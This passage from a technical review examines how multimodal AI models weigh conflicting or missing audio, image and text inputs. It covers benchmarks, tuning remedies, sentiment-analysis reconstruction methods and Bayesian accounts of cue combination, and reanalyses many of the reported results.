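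Their behavioural evidence also has a problem, because a bias towards answering "Yes" could explain it. InternVideo2, another audio-visual model, scored 60.1% on the full *AVHBench* (2024), which asks whether sounds and objects are present in a clip or only suggested by it, and 27.8% on the conflict clips. Sudheer and colleagues infer that conflict actively misleads the model, since guessing would give 50%. But "No" was the right answer for 92% of the conflict clips, so a model that ignored the clips and said "Yes" three times out of four would score 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%. Sudheer and colleagues recognised the imbalance and used the balanced full benchmark to judge their attempts at a remedy.

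Those attempts were three successive kinds of training, meant to tie each sound more closely to its matching frame or to stop the model from relying on one channel. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 50.2%. Only the bias changed, as "Yes" answers fell from 2,895 to 1,853.

### Training a model to follow the question

Chen and colleagues had much more success with training that included clips where the shortcut fails. They paired each of 1,207 training clips with ten soundtracks from other classes, which gave 13,277 videos including the originals, and asked a visual and an audio question about each. When the soundtrack has been swapped, the two questions have different answers, so a model that always names the visible object gets the audio question wrong.

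They call this alignment tuning, and it changes little of the model. They used LoRA, a common method that keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction, BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx.

After tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on swapped clips rose from 25.2% to 79.8% for audio questions and from 58.7% to 94.4% for visual ones. Its highest Cohen's d for video tokens rose from about 0.6 to 1.6. With similar but more limited tuning, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on audio questions about swapped clips rose from 18.5% to 81.8%, so that model probably already had the information about sound before tuning.

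Some of the gain may come from practice with the classes and the format. To check, the researchers trained another version on 29 of the 58 training classes. On swapped clips from the other 29, its accuracy on audio questions rose from 24.6% to 55.1%, so much of the skill carries over to new sounds. It carries over less well to free description: when asked to describe the audio, the fully tuned model scored 32.1%, compared with 32.5% before tuning.

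False captions still misled the tuned model, mainly on audio questions. With a false caption, it got 91.9% of visual questions right but only 28.6% of audio questions. Chen and colleagues count the second figure as a gain of almost 17 points over the untuned model. But the tuned model gets 88.1% of audio questions right without the caption, so a false caption now lowers its accuracy by about 60 points, compared with 35 before tuning.

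Answering from the channel named in the question is also a different skill from comparing channels. On AVHBench, tuning raised accuracy on questions about imagined sounds from 71.7% to 79.9%, but accuracy on whether the sound and picture match stayed at 49.6%. Ma and Lin trained on all four combinations of each pair, labelled by the channel in the question, and gained 7.2 points on matching and 5.8 on imagined sounds, from a lower starting score. On their own held-out questions, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, so the image still had some influence when it should have been ignored.

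### "None of the above" and step-by-step reasoning

Chen and colleagues also added "None of the above" to the list of classes. This is the only right answer to a visual question about black frames or an audio question about silence. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose it for 47.4% of the black videos but only 3.8% of the silent ones. Gemini-2.0-Flash chose it for 3.0% and 1.1%, respectively.

The tuned Qwen model chose the extra option for 90.3% of the black videos, up from 10.9% before tuning, although its training had included neither black frames nor that option. For silent clips, the figure fell from 9.9% to zero. The researchers suggest that the visible dog still leads the model to report a bark, but their other results don't fit this well. On silent clips without the extra option, the tuned model named the visible object's sound only 16.2% of the time, down from 54.4%. It still named a sound, but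 usually not one that matched the picture.

Prompting the untuned Qwen to reason step by step before answering raised its score on audio questions about swapped clips from 25.2% to 31.2%, but lowered its score on visual questions about matching clips by ten points. With step-by-step reasoning, the tuned model fell from 79.8% to 55.1% on audio questions about swapped clips, while its visual scores held. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model describes the picture in its reasoning and then answers from that description. That would explain why the tuned model got worse only on audio questions, though they didn't test this by removing the descriptions.

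Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten models the option to abstain and found a related drawback of step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy on intact clips from 90% to 96%, but it cut the model's score from 81% to 51% when they replaced all three channels with unrelated content, which made abstaining almost always right.

### Is damage to two channels worse than damage to one?

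Swapped soundtracks are useful for diagnosis, but blurred frames and patchy sound are more common in practice. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept every channel in place and degraded it by increasing amounts. It tested 14 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, on 273 multiple-choice examples. Deleting or shuffling words, adding visual noise and cutting out stretches of sound had the largest effects. At the highest severity, each lowered the models' scores by at least seven points on average. Low resolution and distorted audio had little effect.

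They then tested 29 combinations of damage on four models and compared each score with the model's lowest score when only one channel was damaged. Combined damage seldom pushed a model below that score. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest single-channel score was 67.4%, with heavy word deletion, and no combination took it lower. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus fell below its own single-channel low in three of the 29 combinations, by at most 1.09 points. A model's lowest score under combined damage was therefore close to its lowest under single-channel damage. Adding up the separate losses would overstate the damage, by an average of 22.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash when all three channels were damaged.

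Part of this reassuring result comes from how the researchers chose the examples. Annotators removed any damaged picture or soundtrack they could no longer interpret, leaving only 64% at the highest severity. The remaining examples are probably easier, which would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.3% with noisy pictures and missing sound, higher than its 84.2% on clean inputs.

With heavy visual noise, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower when the text had light word deletion than when it had heavy deletion. Models may keep relying on text that looks nearly intact and turn to other evidence once the text is clearly damaged. Kang and colleagues offer a similar explanation but note that the scores alone can't confirm it.

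They also report that a damaged picture or soundtrack does slightly more harm than a missing one, which would be a reason to discard a bad channel. But in their own picture tests, nine of the 14 models did worse with no picture than with the noisiest one, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus did 12 points worse.

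## When only one channel holds the deciding fact

When one channel holds the answer and the others are about something else, a model has to find the right fact and use it. Wang and colleagues study this in *Compose and Fuse* with small logic puzzles, which let them control which channel carries each fact.

Every fact links a subject to an attribute, as in "Erin is friendly". The model receives it as a written sentence, as the same sentence in a synthetic voice, or as a simple labelled diagram. The rules and the question always arrive as text. One puzzle contains the following:

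- Image: a diagram linking Erin to "friendly".
- Text: "Dan is sleepy."
- Audio: a voice saying "Erin is spiky."
- Rules: blue people are tasty, red people are clean, smart or sleepy people are curious, and friendly people are purple.
- Question: does it follow that Erin is curious, purple, tasty or clean?

Only the diagram supports the correct answer, "purple". The audio doesn't help, because no rule mentions spiky people. The text can mislead, because a model that attributes Dan's sleepiness to Erin will choose "curious".

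### Accuracy by channel

The researchers ran 1,000 puzzles per condition on four small open models. When all the facts, relevant and irrelevant, came in a single channel, the models averaged 94.5% accuracy for text, 74.7% for audio and 65.3% for diagrams. Random guessing would score 25%.

The researchers then put the deciding fact in one channel and irrelevant facts in the other two. The "fact in" columns below give the models' accuracy. In a contradictory version, each channel supports a different option and the fourth option is wrong. The "follows" columns give the share of these puzzles in which the model chose each channel's answer.

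| Model | Fact in text | Fact in image | Fact in audio | Follows text | Follows image | Follows audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 74.9% | 74.3% | 53.5% | 33.7% | 49.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 84.1% | 50.8% | 90.8% | 37.6% | 17.2% | 44.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 91.0% | 66.8% | 78.2% | 49.0% | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 70.7% | 58.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 31.9% | 19.1% |

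Average accuracy fell from 94.5% on text-only puzzles to 80.2% when the deciding fact stayed in text but the irrelevant facts were presented as sound and pictures. The text-only puzzles had irrelevant facts too, so the change in format lowered accuracy. Phi-4 lost about 26 points and MiniCPM almost none.

Averaged over all three positions of the deciding fact, accuracy was 70.3%, 24 points below text alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker channels diluting stronger ones, but much of it occurs because the fact is in the image or the audio two times out of three, and the models handle those channels less well even on their own. The three single-channel scores average 78.2%, so mixing the channels accounts for only about 8 of the 24 points.

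They also conclude that the models' preferences in the contradictory puzzles often don't match their strengths. Baichuan, for example, followed the diagram most often, although diagrams were its worst channel when used alone. But the table suggests a closer match, because for Qwen, MiniCPM and Phi-4 the three "follows" figures are in the same order as the three accuracies. Baichuan is the exception, and its accuracies for text and image are almost equal. So these models seem to follow the channel whose facts they use best when all three are present, though we can't tell from the figures which causes the other.

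In the complementary version, the answer depends on three facts, and each channel holds one. For example, Erin is clean if she is friendly, purple and red. Other rules make her soft if she is purple and red but not friendly, big if she is friendly and purple but not red, and scary if she is friendly and red but not purple. A model that misses one channel and treats the missing fact as false will therefore choose the wrong option that matches that channel. The models averaged 52.0% on this version, compared with 73.2% when all three facts were given as diagrams and 94.6% when they were given as text.

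Wang and colleagues take this as a separate failure to combine evidence, but having three chances to lose a fact may be enough to explain it for some models. Multiplying each model's three accuracies from the table gives 30% for Baichuan and 48% for MiniCPM, close to their actual scores of 30% and 49%. Qwen did somewhat better than its product (50% against 39%) and Phi-4 did far better (79% against 21%). The comparison is crude because the accuracies include lucky guesses, but none of the four models scored below its product.

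### Finding a fact and using it

To find out why the models fail the puzzles, Wang and colleagues tested recognition separately. They asked three of the models which of four facts appeared anywhere in the input, and the answers were nearly perfect. The same models also reasoned well from text. The researchers conclude that the models have difficulty recognizing facts and reasoning from them in one step, and they call this the task-composition bottleneck.

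However, a model can pass the recognition test by spotting a word in the input, without identifying whom it describes. In the paper's example, the options are that Erin is sticky, friendly, scary or green, and "friendly" is the only one of those words in the input. The full puzzle is harder because the model must keep Erin's attributes apart from Dan's.

The main remedy is a two-step prompt. The model first lists the facts in each channel, then receives the rules and the question along with its own list. This raised accuracy substantially. In the puzzle about Erin, Qwen listed all three facts correctly but credited each one to the wrong channel. For instance, it attributed Erin's friendliness to the text when that fact was in the image. It still answered "purple", because the answer doesn't depend on where a fact came from. But if a user had told it to prioritize the image over the text,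 the same error could have led it to rely on the wrong fact.

The other remedy changes the attention weights, a_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T), where s_i is the raw score for token i. The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it spreads attention more evenly. Simple classifiers trained on the attention weights identified perfectly which channel a fact came from, mostly from the first four layers, but could not reliably distinguish useful facts from irrelevant ones. Raising T in those four layers improved accuracy considerably, while raising it in later layers had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the classifiers alone that early attention is part of the problem, because changing the attention improved the answers.

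The puzzles test little of a model's ability to see and hear. Their labelled diagrams and clear synthetic voices are already close to text, whereas a model must first interpret laughter or a smirk.

### Describing the input before answering

An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, tested a similar remedy on real images and recordings. They argue that models often encode what is in a sound or picture but fail to use it in their answers. As evidence, they compared models' descriptions of an input with their answers to questions about it. When the researchers added a second channel and then irrelevant text, the answers got worse while the descriptions held up.

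The descriptions were graded more leniently, though. A judge model listed the key elements of a reference description, and a reply counted as a success if it contained even one of them. A model could therefore pass by writing "a man is talking", even if it hadn't recognized the words the question depended on.

To study what happens inside the models, the researchers introduced a measure called token-level modality alignment. The score for input token j is s_j = max_k cos(h_j, r_k), where h_j is that token's vector in the last layer and r_k is the vector of the k-th token in the reply. A high score means the input token's vector is very similar to that of at least one reply token. Text tokens scored higher than image and audio tokens and received far more attention, even when the text was irrelevant to the question.

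They then blanked tokens with low, medium or high alignment in turn. Answers worsened most when the high-alignment tokens were blanked, while descriptions stayed about as good. So the measure picks out tokens that matter to the answer. But a high score can't establish that a token is relevant, since unrelated text scores high too, and An and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

The proposed remedy, Omni-Catalyst, has the model describe the sound or picture and then answer using both the description and the original input. It raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across seven models. On OmniBench, whose questions need both image and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 46.5% to 51.7%. Almost all of the improvement came from clips with speech, where the model gained 12.9 points, compared with 0.7 for sound events and 1.8 for music. The standard prompt asks for a word-for-word transcript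 of any speech, so this model benefits mostly from having a transcript. The larger Qwen3-Omni-30B gained only one point overall.

In a separate comparison on OmniBench, the Qwen2.5-Omni models did worse when their own descriptions replaced the original input. They scored 45.2% with the original sound and image, 42.6% when a description replaced the sound, and 34.3% when descriptions replaced both. When the models kept both inputs, adding their own description of the sound gave 45.7%, and adding one of the image lowered the score to 40.2%. With a human-written description of the sound, they reached 53.1%. If the models had already extracted everything they needed from the sound, their own descriptions should have helped nearly as much, so part of the problem is still that they miss information in the sound.

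Having a model write down what it perceives before it answers can also backfire. In the ALME tests, which paired speech with a wrong transcript, forcing models to transcribe the speech first made them follow the text even more.

### Rebuilding a missing channel

A description can't help when the channel is missing. Researchers in sentiment analysis, who classify a speaker's mood from words, voice and face, often try to reconstruct the missing channel from the others.

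*Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities via Semantic-aware Completeness based Reconstruction* (Choi, Joe and colleagues, 2026) describes TCMR, a system that repairs damaged transcripts. Losing the single word "love" can remove the sentiment from a sentence, while losing several minor words may change nothing. TCMR therefore estimates a completeness score w between 0 and 1, rather than judging the damage by the share of missing words as earlier methods did. It computes the repaired text as H = w·H_text + (1 − w)·H_proxy, where H_text represents the surviving words and H_proxy is a substitute generated from voice and face.

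To train the estimator, the researchers used a classifier that had learned sentiment from complete transcripts. The target for w was the probability this classifier assigned to the correct sentiment when given the damaged transcript. This target measures how well the surviving words support the right answer rather than how complete the transcript is, so an intact but sarcastic sentence could get a low target. In classifying video clips from the CMU-MOSI collection as positive or negative, TCMR averaged 72.0% across damage levels from 0 to 90%, compared with 70.0% for LNLN, an earlier system that relies on the share of missing words.

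*OMG-Agent* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reconstruction of a missing channel among three components. A planner built on Qwen2.5-Omni infers from the remaining channels what the missing one should convey and writes this as a structured plan. A retriever then finds the most similar examples in an external collection and averages their features, giving closer matches more weight. Finally, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, uses the plan and the retrieved examples to generate the missing channel's features. These features are numbers for a classifier and can't be played as audio or read as text.

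The table gives two-way accuracy on CMU-MOSI. CorrKD, one of the systems that Dai and colleagues use for comparison, doesn't reconstruct missing channels.

| Channels available | OMG-Agent | CorrKD |
|---|---|---|
| Language, vision and audio | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Language and vision | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Language and audio | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Vision and audio | 66.8% | 64.0% |
| Language only | 86.7% | 85.2% |
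| Vision only | 65.7% | 59.6% |
| Audio only | 64.4% | 60.1% |

OMG-Agent's score drops 1.9 points without audio, 2.6 without vision and 22.4 without language. Reconstruction recovers little of the loss from missing language. OMG-Agent leads CorrKD by 2.8 points when language is missing, but it already leads by 3.2 when all three channels are present. Its lead is larger when only vision or only audio remains, so the generated features may help more in those cases.

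The size of the gap also depends on how the system represents each channel. It uses 35 measurements of facial muscles for vision, 74 acoustic measurements for audio, and a 768-number vector for language from BERT, a network trained on large amounts of text. Better representations of the face or voice might make those channels more useful.

### The language shortcut

Systems that get so much of their accuracy from words may keep relying on them even when they mislead. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the language shortcut. In one of the paper's clips, a speaker says sarcastically that there is "no place I would rather be than here". A model that follows the transcript takes this as a sign of a good mood.

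The researchers studied a model in which each channel enters a small language model as a block of tokens. If a channel is missing, a learned placeholder fills its block and the prompt lists the available channels. They could therefore remove the text from a clip and retest the same model.

Across four collections of clips, the model was right on 90–98% of the clips in which words, voice and face all suggested the correct sentiment. When the words suggested the wrong sentiment and the voice or face the right one, it was right on only 17–59%. Without the text, it was right on 63–87% of the same clips. The researchers selected these clips for this conflict, so removing the text was bound to help. Still, the result confirms that the model could often read the voice or face correctly and that the words changed its answer.

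Relying on the words usually works. OMG-Agent is right 86.7% of the time from language alone and 65.7% from vision alone. If errors in the two channels are independent, then when the channels disagree, the prediction from language is right with probability 0.867 × 0.343 / (0.867 × 0.343 + 0.133 × 0.657) = 77%. A model that always followed the words would do well on average but fail on most sarcasm.

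Wang, Xiao and colleagues also collected 620 clips in which the words are misleading, had human annotators check them, and tested general-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best model got 32.7% right. That score alone is weak evidence of whether the models used the voice or face, because a clip was included only if most of a panel of text-only language models got it wrong. Reversing one text-only model's answers gives 94.4% on these clips, but 0.7% on another 280 in which the words are right and a facial expression or gesture misleads. Better evidence comes from three vision-language models, which lost between 46 and 53 points on the 620 clips when the researchers added the transcript to the muted video.

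Letting the other channels overrule the text can introduce errors. On one Chinese dataset, when the voice or face clearly disagreed with the words, researchers replaced the model's answer with the one from the disagreeing channel. Accuracy on clips with misleading words rose from 58.6% to 72.3%, but on clips where all channels agreed it fell from 93.7% to 86.8%, because answers based on the voice or face alone were often wrong and replaced correct ones.

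The proposed training method, CoVeR, teaches the model to judge each channel separately. When the judgments conflict, CoVeR skips the usual training signal for the combined answer, so the model isn't pushed to fit a label that the text contradicts. On the 620 clips, accuracy rose only slightly, from 58.8% to 61.7%, and always answering "negative" would score 61.9%. But with CoVeR, the model got 93.6% of the other 280 clips right, so it isn't simply giving one answer.

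### Trained with pictures, tested without them

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found that models trained on text and images usually did worse when tested without the image than models trained on text alone. They compared 27 combinations of model design and dataset, including hateful memes, chest X-rays and questions about whether a picture supports a sentence. In 26 of them, models with both channels did best, text-only models came second, and models trained on both but tested without the image came last. Removing the image lowered F1 (a score that balances false alarms against misses) by an average of 4.74 points, and by as much as 20.29.

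Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and some directions in the input affect the output much more than others. The researchers compared the most influential directions in layers of the jointly trained model with those in the same layers of a matching text-only model. If V and U hold the top k directions for the joint and text-only models respectively, the angles between them are θ_i = arccos σ_i(VᵀU), where σ_i is the i-th singular value. An angle of zero means the two layers respond to the same direction. Their explanation is that joint training makes the layers that combine text and image respond more to directions that are useful when both are present, so those layers handle text alone less well.

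Larger average angles correlated with larger losses when the image was missing (0.91 after adjusting for model family). To test whether the angles matter, the researchers rotated the main directions of one layer back towards the text-only model and left the rest unchanged. On the picture-and-sentence task, this raised F1 without the image from 66.4 to 74.4 for one design. It raised the score of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, by only 0.01, so a single misaligned layer can't be the whole explanation.

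Another, more ordinary explanation is that the jointly trained models had been trained only on inputs with images. When the researchers trained models on inputs with and without images, F1 without the image rose by 13.6 points for that design and by 4.4 for BLIP-2. Both gains were larger than those from rotating a layer, though this training lowered performance with the image slightly more than rotation did. Ahmed and colleagues' retraining on blank and wrong images, which taught models to decline to answer, is consistent with this explanation.

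### When a reconstruction counts as evidence

Reconstruction can make the remaining evidence easier to use, but it can't recover information that only the missing channel held. Suppose a system generates a channel G from the observed channels X, using stored examples and random noise that are independent of the clip. If Y is the speaker's true sentiment, then I(Y; X, G) = I(Y; X), so X and G together carry as much information about Y as X does alone. For example, a transcript reconstructed from a smile is based only on the smile and on what people usually say when they smile.

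When a model infers a smile from laughter, a later step that treats the two as independent counts the same evidence twice. If the laughter raises the chance that the speaker is joking from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, counting the inferred smile as separate evidence of equal strength raises it to 16 to 1, or 94%.

OMG-Agent merges the generated features with the observed ones before classifying the clip. Dai and colleagues train the classifier on such mixtures, so it may learn to give the generated part less weight. Neither a majority vote nor a general-purpose language model that is given reports from several processors has had this training. Part of OMG-Agent's generated channel comes from retrieved examples, which could make a typical reaction look like the speaker's own.

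Marking a channel as missing is sometimes better than reconstructing it. Sui and colleagues compared SMIL, which reconstructs the missing channel's features, with a plain marker for "no image". SMIL scored higher on the picture-and-sentence task, 72.2 against 66.4, but slightly lower on both hateful memes and chest X-rays. The placeholders that Wang, Xiao and colleagues use also mark the gap for the model. TCMR instead blends the surviving words and the substitute into a single vector, so later steps cannot determine how much of the "text" the speaker actually said.

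## Image against text: what decides which one a model follows

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave false descriptions of pictures to ten vision-language models, which take images and text but no sound. They concluded that the models have "blind faith in text". Other researchers soon found models that follow the picture even when the question is about the caption. Both findings make sense if a model adds up the evidence from the image and the text, because which one it follows then depends on how much evidence each supplies.

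### "Blind faith in text"

Deng and colleagues used 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of short descriptions, one leading to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. For irrelevant text, they used passages from Wikipedia. Every prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

Their main measure is the text preference ratio, p_text / (p_text + p_image), where p_text is the share of answers that match the answer the model gives from the text alone, and p_image is the share that match the answer it gives from the picture alone. The ratio counts only questions where those two answers differ. The table gives results for photographs with false descriptions.

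| Model | Accuracy, no description | Accuracy, false description | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The phrase "blind faith" fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet. The ratio can also understate the harm because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, has a fairly low ratio but lost 35 points of accuracy.

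The preference varied even within one model. On mathematical figures, GPT-4o's ratio rose to 49% and Claude Sonnet's to 29%. Both models answered fewer than 60% of those questions correctly from the picture alone, so they may have relied more on text because the pictures were harder to interpret.

In one task, models had to identify a web page's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. Planting a false brand name in the code, as a phishing site can, cut the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, from 87.4% to 41.4%, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o.

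Deng and colleagues found that instructions had little effect on the ratio. Changing "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Larger LLaVA-NeXT models followed false text less often, and text that looked relevant to the question misled models more than random text did. Putting the text before the image made one model, Phi-3.5, follow the text more, a result that later work traced to the layout of the prompt. Models also tended to follow whichever source gave them the more certain answer on its own, and when neither did, they often gave a third answer.

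Extra training on only 1,000 examples, with true, false and irrelevant text mixed in, raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 28.7% to 71.3% when the description was false. When the description was true, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it also made less use of helpful text.

The paper's theoretical explanation is that models train on far more text than images. With N text-only examples and M multimodal ones, the upper bound on a model's average loss contains the term ε·N/(N + M) for multimodal inputs and ε·M/(N + M) for text, where ε is the error that comes from learning both kinds of data together. If there are nine times as many text-only examples, ε is multiplied by 0.9 for multimodal inputs and by 0.1 for text. But a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, and a model that handles multimodal inputs badly won't necessarily err towards the text. If the argument is right, almost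 every vision-language model should show a preference for text, since most start from a language model trained on text.

### Models that follow the picture

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked four seven-billion-parameter models to report the content of either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on caption questions than on picture questions, even though repeating a caption should be easy. Most wrong answers named the object from the other source.

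Qwen2.5-VL usually answered from the source the question asked about. It failed mainly on questions about images from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, where it often gave the caption's answer instead. These images are only 32 pixels wide, so they may have contained too little evidence to outweigh a clear caption.

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) found an even sharper contrast between models on CLEVR-Conflict, a controlled set of image-text contradictions. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. The task matters as well. In *Mixed Signals* (2025), the gap ranged from 85.1 points in favour of text to 56.8 in favour of images, and models shifted towards images as the questions became more complex.

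Failure to detect the contradiction doesn't seem to be the cause. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and could recover both the picture's label and the caption's. In the last layers, the classifiers could also distinguish matching labels from mismatched ones almost perfectly. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar conflict signal in the middle layers of LLaVA-OneVision. The attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict and to resolving it diverged at different stages of the network.

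### Certainty about each source

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, made pictures and sentences whose difficulty they could adjust separately. An easy picture shows a red square in plain view, while a hard one shows it small, partly hidden and surrounded by other shapes. An easy text describes the square as blue, and a hard one describes it as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, so identifying the colour requires knowing that these wings are blue.

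The researchers gave the model each source alone and measured the entropy H of its answer, which is low when almost all the probability falls on one word. They computed the relative uncertainty, ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v), where t stands for text and v for vision. If H_t is 0.2 and H_v is 0.6, ΔH is −1, so the text is the easier source.

In all six LLaVA and Qwen models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which they followed each source half the time. It was below zero for the Qwen models, which means the text had to be easier than the picture for them to follow both equally often. For the LLaVA models, it was near or above zero.

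The balance point helps separate ability from preference. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL, largely because it interpreted these pictures better. But Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, and so the stronger preference for pictures.

Near the balance point, the leading answer also switched back and forth between layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average, compared with 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier.

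These curves don't show how a model combines its sources, because a model that always switched to the more certain source could produce the same gradual shift, on average, as one that blended the two.

### How people combine sight and touch

Psychologists have asked the same question about the human senses. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes a classic experiment in which Rock and Victor had people grasp an object while viewing it through a distorting lens. People reported the size they saw rather than the size they felt. In later experiments with blurred vision, touch could dominate instead.

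Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, accounted for both outcomes with one rule. They measured how precisely people judged an object's height by sight alone and by touch alone, and from this predicted their judgments with both. The predicted estimate is a weighted average:

S = w_V·S_V + w_H·S_H, with w_V = σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²) and w_H = 1 − w_V

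S_V and S_H are the estimates from sight and touch (the H stands for "haptic"), and σ_V and σ_H are their typical errors. Suppose an object looks 55 mm high, with a typical error of 1 mm, and feels 50 mm high, with a typical error of 2 mm. Sight gets a weight of 4/5, and the combined estimate is 54 mm. If blur raises the error of sight to 4 mm, its weight drops to 1/5 and the combined estimate drops to 51 mm. People's judgments came close to the rule's predictions, and touch dominated once the researchers added enough visual noise.

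The rule assumes that both senses measure the same thing. *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli* reports that healthy people don't combine sight and touch in this way when the two don't match in space. A false caption may be more like that case than like a noisy measurement of the picture.

### Adding up the evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, adapted this idea to models that choose between two answers. They assembled 2,765 conflicts, 2,000 from Deng and colleagues' photographs and documents and 765 from a collection of real-world scenes. In each, the text supports an answer a_T and the image supports a different answer a_V. For example, a passage describes a gray sky and the photograph shows a blue one.

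They damaged each channel in steps, with six levels of blur for the image and six levels of word noise for the text, from no words replaced at random to all of them. Every combination of the two gives a grid of 36 versions per conflict. For each version they computed the model's preference as a log-odds score:

s_J = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q)]

Here t is the text, v is the image and q is the question. A positive score s_J favours the text's answer, and 1/(1 + e^(−s_J)) is the probability of choosing that answer over the other.

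The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the score into evidence and prior:

s_J = log [P(t, v | q, a_T) / P(t, v | q, a_V)] + π_0

The prior, π_0 = log [P(a_T | q) / P(a_V | q)], is the model's preference when it has only the question. The other term compares how likely this text and image would be under each answer.

Next comes an assumption: once the answer is fixed, text and image are independent. Their joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

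s_J = e_T + e_V + π_0

The text evidence e_T is log [P(t | q, a_T) / P(t | q, a_V)], and e_V is the same expression for the image. We can't observe either directly, but we can calculate both from tests that give the model one channel at a time. With the text alone, the score is s_T = e_T + π_0, so e_T = s_T − π_0. Likewise, e_V = s_V − π_0.

Finally, Barua and colleagues allow a model to give one channel more weight than the other:

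s_J = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

In this rule, damage to a channel weakens its evidence, moving e_T or e_V closer to zero, while the weights β_T and β_V stay fixed for a given model and dataset. In Ernst and Banks's rule, the weights themselves change as a sense becomes less reliable.

A model can follow the text even when it gives the image more weight. Suppose β_T = 0.6, β_V = 1.0 and π_0 = 0. The text states its answer plainly, so e_T = 4, while the image supports the other answer less strongly, with e_V = −2. The score is 0.6 × 4 − 1.0 × 2 = 0.4, and the model chooses the text's answer with a probability of 60%. If blur weakens e_V to −0.5 and the weights stay the same, the score rises to 1.9 and the probability to 87%. With the same weights and e_V = 0, the score is 2.4 and the probability is 92%.

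### How well the rule predicts

The researchers fitted the two weights on versions with at most one damaged channel, then used them to predict the scores for new conflicts in which both channels were damaged. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit. A weight ratio above 1 means the model gives text more weight, and an evidence ratio above 1 means the undamaged text supplied stronger evidence than the undamaged image.

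| Model | R² | β_T/β_V, documents | β_T/β_V, photographs | β_T/β_V, scenes | Evidence ratio, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.9–3.1 |

Text supplied stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset, partly because the test passage states its answer directly while the model has to interpret the image. Much of the apparent preference for text could therefore be a reasonable response to clearer evidence. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, however, give the image more weight.

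The rule also explains why the same model's preference changes with the task. The ratio of Qwen3.5's weighted text evidence to its weighted image evidence was 0.95 on documents, 1.14 on photographs and 1.94 on scenes, and its preference for the text's answer rose in the same order.

Barua and colleagues compared the rule with several others. One of these, a switching rule, follows whichever channel gives the more decisive answer on its own, and its R² was 0.22 to 0.35 lower. They take this as evidence that models blend the channels rather than switch between them. But the switching rule was at a disadvantage because it had no fitted weights. Compared with the plain sum e_T + e_V + π_0, which also has no fitted weights, its R² was only about 0.03 lower for three of the models and 0.11 lower for Qwen2.5-VL.

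A more convincing test used a random forest, which is flexible enough to have learned a switching rule from the data. The forest improved R² by at most 0.015, and adding a term for interaction between the channels improved R² by at most 0.001.

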